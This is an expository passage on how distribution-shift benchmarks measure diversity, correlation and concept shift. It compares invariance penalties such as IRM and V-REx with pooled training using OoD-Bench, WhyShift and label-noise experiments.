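Defenders of the penalties argue that their results on shared benchmarks are weak because most of those benchmarks barely contain the shift that penalties target, a change in spurious correlations. Testing this requires measuring what kind of shift each dataset contains. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) measured two kinds of shift in the datasets and then compared methods on each kind.

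### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye and colleagues assume that some features determine the label in the same way everywhere. They measure shift in the remaining features, such as background and style. Diversity shift comes from features that occur only in training or only at test, such as pencil lines when a model trained on photographs is tested on sketches. Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both but relate differently to the label in each.

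Let z be a value of these remaining features, with density p(z) in training and q(z) at test:

D_div = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over values that occur in only one of the two

D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z) · q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over values that occur in both

Both measures lie between 0 and 1. In Colored MNIST, z is the color. Half the images are red and half are green in both training and test, so the diversity shift is zero. Color agrees with the label 85% of the time in the pooled training data and 10% at test, so the probability of each label given a color changes by 0.75, which makes the correlation shift 0.75.

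Photographs don't come with a list of features, so Ye and colleagues estimate the two measures:

1. Train a network to tell, from an image and its label, whether the example comes from training or test.
2. Take the eight features that the network computes for each image.
3. Estimate the density of these features in training and at test by placing a small bell curve on each example.
4. Evaluate the two formulas on 10,000 sampled feature values.

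They checked the method on versions of Colored MNIST with one training environment, in which color matched the class 10% of the time. When color matched the class 90% of the time at test, the correlation shift was 0.80 by the formula, and the method estimated 0.67. When the digits turned blue at test, it estimated a diversity shift of 0.93 and a correlation shift of zero. So the method identifies the right kind of shift but somewhat underestimates its size.

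### How these relate to covariate and concept shift

Correlation shift is concept shift for the spurious feature alone, but for the whole input it can be a covariate shift, as with the cow on sand. Ye and colleagues in fact assume a fixed rule that assigns a label to every input, which would make both of their shifts covariate shifts in the whole image. (Colored MNIST breaks this assumption, because its color carries information about the label noise.)

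Covariate shift also includes changes that neither measure detects. Suppose the share of night photographs rises from 10% to 50% for every animal. P(X) changes a lot, but both measures are zero because night photographs occur in both the training and test data and don't help predict the animal. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes diversity shift as a generalization of covariate shift, but this example has covariate shift and no diversity shift. The paper treats correlation shift as a latent shift, in which a hidden variable is correlated with both the label and some of the features.

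### Where the datasets fall

Most of the datasets have mainly one kind of shift. Diversity shift dominates in PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17. Correlation shift dominates in Colored MNIST, a modified CelebA, and NICO (a set of animal and vehicle photographs). This supports the defenders' reply, since Colored MNIST is the only one of these three in DomainBed, and it is artificial.

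These 2021 accuracies, in percent, help show whether penalties outperform pooled training where correlation shift dominates. Each method's score is the number of datasets on which its accuracy was above pooled training's error margin, minus the number on which it was below.

| Method | Average, four diversity datasets | Diversity score | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO | Correlation score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
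| Pooled training | 70.5 | 0 | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 | 0 |
| V-REx | 70.0 | −1 | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 | +1 |
| Group DRO | 68.9 | −1 | 32.5 | 87.5 | 71.0 | +1 |
| IRM | 70.3 | −1 | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 | 0 |
| IGA | 70.2 | 0 | 29.7 | 86.2 | 71.0 | −1 |
| AND-mask | 69.2 | −2 | 27.2 | 86.2 | 71.2 | −2 |

V-REx and group DRO rank below pooled training under diversity shift and above it under correlation shift, but their positive scores under correlation shift come entirely from Colored MNIST. On CelebA and NICO, no method in the table is clearly better than pooled training. Ye and colleagues conclude that current methods are still largely vulnerable to spurious correlations.

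The scores are also crude. V-REx gained a point on PACS for beating pooled training by 0.3 percentage points, because pooled training's standard error there was 0.0. Tuning favored the penalties on the correlation-shift datasets, because the researchers selected models using test-domain data for Colored MNIST and CelebA but training-domain data for PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita.

The AND-mask's low score on Colored MNIST is expected, since color helps predict the label in both training environments. IGA's low score is harder to explain, because Koyama and Yamaguchi reported 62.0%. They computed gradients on the full dataset, so smaller batches may explain the difference.

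### When a benchmark rewards ignoring a spurious feature

A benchmark can contain correlation shift and still favor models that use the spurious feature. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this is usually the case. Their warning sign is "accuracy on the line", where models with higher accuracy on the training distribution also have higher accuracy on the shifted test data. If using spurious features substantially lowered test accuracy, the models that exploited them best would tend to have high training accuracy and low test accuracy.

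Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. A related abstract, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states one such condition, which is that the spurious correlation must reverse at test time or its signal must become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

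A small example shows how weak the spurious correlation has to be. Let the label be +1 or −1. The invariant feature is the label plus normal noise of variance 1. The spurious feature is s times the label plus independent noise with the same distribution, and s = 1 in training. The most accurate classifier in training adds the two features, and its accuracy for a given s is Φ((1 + s)/√2).

| Strength s of the spurious feature | Accuracy with both features | Accuracy with the invariant feature only |
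| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (training) | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.7 | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| −1 | 50.0% | 84.1% |

Ignoring the spurious feature improves test accuracy only if s falls below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. A benchmark with s = 0.7 at test has a correlation shift, and accuracy drops, but a method that removed the spurious feature would have lower accuracy than pooled training.

Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most display accuracy on the line, which they take as a sign that these datasets are misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the audit drew on DomainBed and WILDS, and many of the image datasets failed. The same article identifies CivilComments as a text dataset where spurious correlations are a real concern. CivilComments is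 also the WILDS dataset on which group DRO most clearly outperformed pooled training. For future benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disrupt existing correlations.

Colored MNIST meets the condition when color reverses at test, but only if the training environments don't already include a reversal. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth domain to the usual three. Accuracy in the worst domain stayed far below the median when color in the added domain correlated with the label in the usual direction, but came much closer to the median when the added domain was a second reversed one. Whether a benchmark tests spurious correlations therefore depends on its training environments as well as its test data.

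### Label noise and the limits of Colored MNIST

In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) identify label noise as one condition under which penalties should beat pooled training. Their theory concerns a linear classifier with enough irrelevant inputs to memorize every training example. Gradient descent then tends to find the solution with the smallest weights, so whether the classifier relies on invariant or spurious features depends on which require smaller weights.

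Let n be the number of examples, γ the rate at which the spurious feature matches the true label, and η the rate of label noise. Counting the examples that each classifier has to memorize gives:

- **Invariant features:** nη, the mislabeled examples.
- **Spurious features:** n · [(1 − γ)(1 − η) + γη], the examples whose recorded label differs from the one the feature suggests.

The difference is n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η). Qiao and Low prove that, with high probability, the spurious classifier has the smaller weights if

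‖w_inv‖² − ‖w_spu‖² ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η) · C,

where the left side is the saving from using the simpler feature and C is the average cost of memorizing an example. With 1,000 examples and γ = 0.99, the spurious classifier has to memorize ten more examples than the invariant one if there is no noise, but only five more with 25% noise. Noise therefore makes the shortcut more attractive. With 10,000 examples and 25% noise the difference is 50, so more data makes it less attractive.

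According to Qiao and Low, IRM and V-REx resist memorization. For a single example with label 1, the IRMv1 penalty reverses the ordinary gradient once the model's score exceeds about 1/λ, where λ is the penalty weight, so training stops raising the score. However, their formula turns positive again above a score of about 1.28, or a probability of 78%, so a score that gets past this point can keep rising. The real penalty also squares an average over the whole environment, in which the effects of different examples can cancel.

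On Colored MNIST, pooled training was competitive with IRM and V-REx when there was almost no label noise, but they did much better as noise increased. In longer runs with 25% noise, pooled training and group DRO memorized the wrong labels, while IRM and V-REx mostly did not. Memorization may not fully explain the gap, though. If color matches the recorded label 85% of the time, as in the original task, noise above 15% makes color a better predictor than shape, even with unlimited data.

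For a more realistic test, Qiao and Low added noise to Waterbirds and CelebA. They divided the data in two ways. One imitates Colored MNIST, with two environments that share the common groups equally, while the second gets twice as many examples from the rare groups. The other treats each of the four groups as an environment. These are the worst-group accuracies with 10% noise, in percent:

| Method | Waterbirds, two environments | CelebA, two environments | Waterbirds, four groups | CelebA, four groups |
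| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled training | 64.6 | 65.4 | 61.4 | 63.1 |
| Group DRO | 65.6 | 61.7 | 61.9 | 63.0 |
| IRM | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| V-REx | 66.6 | 69.9 | 59.2 | 60.2 |

V-REx keeps some of its advantage with two environments but loses it with four groups, and IRM does worse than pooled training throughout. Mixup, which trains on blends of examples, performs best on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita with added noise. Pooled training is close behind, and IRM and V-REx rarely match it.

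Qiao and Low offer several reasons why the gains didn't carry over. Pretrained networks need fewer training steps, so they memorize less noise. In CelebA, gender may be harder to learn than hair color, so it isn't much of a shortcut. In the two-environment versions, the strength of the spurious correlation differs by less than 2 percentage points between environments, compared with 10 in Colored MNIST, which leaves little difference to penalize. They also admit that their search was far from complete, since their group DRO results were well below those of Sagawa and colleagues.

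### Concept shift in tabular data

Concept shift is much easier to find in tables of census or traffic records than in photographs, because a table leaves out many things that affect the outcome, while a photograph usually contains what a person needs to label it. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces WhyShift, a test suite of five tabular datasets, and reports results for 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations.

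The paper separates the two kinds of shift with a method that compares the source and the target on inputs common in both. If similar inputs have different labels in the two places, the method attributes the resulting loss of accuracy to concept shift. Among 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, concept shift accounted for more than half of the drop in 87.2%, although the paper's introduction puts the share at 80%.

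Accuracy on the line, the linear relationship between source and target accuracy, also failed to hold. When Liu and colleagues simulated a covariate shift from younger to older people, source accuracy explained 84% of the variation in target accuracy. It explained 19% when models trained on Californian data predicted income in Puerto Rico, and 4% when they predicted the severity of road accidents in Oregon.

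This doesn't necessarily favor penalties, because concept shift can be common, and accuracy on the line absent, without there being a spurious feature that a model should ignore. In the income example, a model trained in California was 81.4% accurate there and 71.8% accurate in Puerto Rico, mostly because of concept shift. The researchers suspected a missing variable and added each person's proficiency in English, which raised accuracy in Puerto Rico to 79.7%. Adding the same column made no significant difference in South Dakota. No penalty could have produced the improvement in Puerto Rico by recovering information that the original columns didn't contain.

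WhyShift doesn't test V-REx or IRM, and its main comparisons train on one source, so a penalty would have no natural environments to compare. It includes group DRO and related methods, with sex or hour of the day as groups where a method requires them. The robust optimization methods ranked very differently across shifts and were sensitive to their settings. Choosing settings with validation data from the target noticeably improved the methods' performance.

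### Whether the harmful shift is rare

If most realistic benchmarks don't penalize the use of spurious features, perhaps most real applications don't either. Koh and colleagues chose the WILDS datasets because their shifts occur in practice. A dataset that Salaudeen and colleagues call misspecified tests reliance on spurious features poorly, but it may still be representative of what users face. Qiao and Low lean toward this view and conjecture that pooled training fails less severely in practice.

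The best evidence against it comes from Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), whose *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* argues that accuracy on the line can result from averaging over different kinds of test examples. Suppose a new model raises accuracy from 70% to 90% on one half of the test set and lowers it from 60% to 55% on the other. The average rises from 65% to 72.5%, which hides the loss.

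OODSelect searches standard test sets for subsets on which models with higher accuracy on the training distribution tend to have lower accuracy. Some of these subsets contain more than half of the test set. Such a search would probably find a few examples by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for subsets this large and semantically coherent.

Rare failures can also be serious. Stanford HAI describes a model that learned to recognize collapsed lungs partly by the chest tubes that doctors insert after diagnosis. Such a model could miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

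Penalties gain little on PACS or Office-Home because the shift they target is rare and the benchmarks are poor. Their gains over pooled training are also small or inconsistent on CelebA, NICO and Waterbirds, where spurious correlations do change, so rarity and poor benchmarks can't explain those results.

### Newer benchmarks

Some newer datasets cover a wider range of shifts. NICO++ has 200,000 images and includes measures of covariate and concept shift. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), these measures showed that earlier datasets covered only a narrow part of the range. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses NICO++ alongside Waterbirds and MetaShift, and addresses spurious correlations in the data by generating four versions of each training image with different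 backgrounds.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on mixtures of ordinary examples and examples with spurious correlations. It then tested them on types of spurious correlation that were not in the fine-tuning data. As the share of spurious examples rose from 0% to 100%, both models became more accurate on the new types but less accurate on ordinary examples. This suggests that varied data can teach a model to avoid shortcuts it hasn't seen, but can also make it less accurate where those shortcuts still work.
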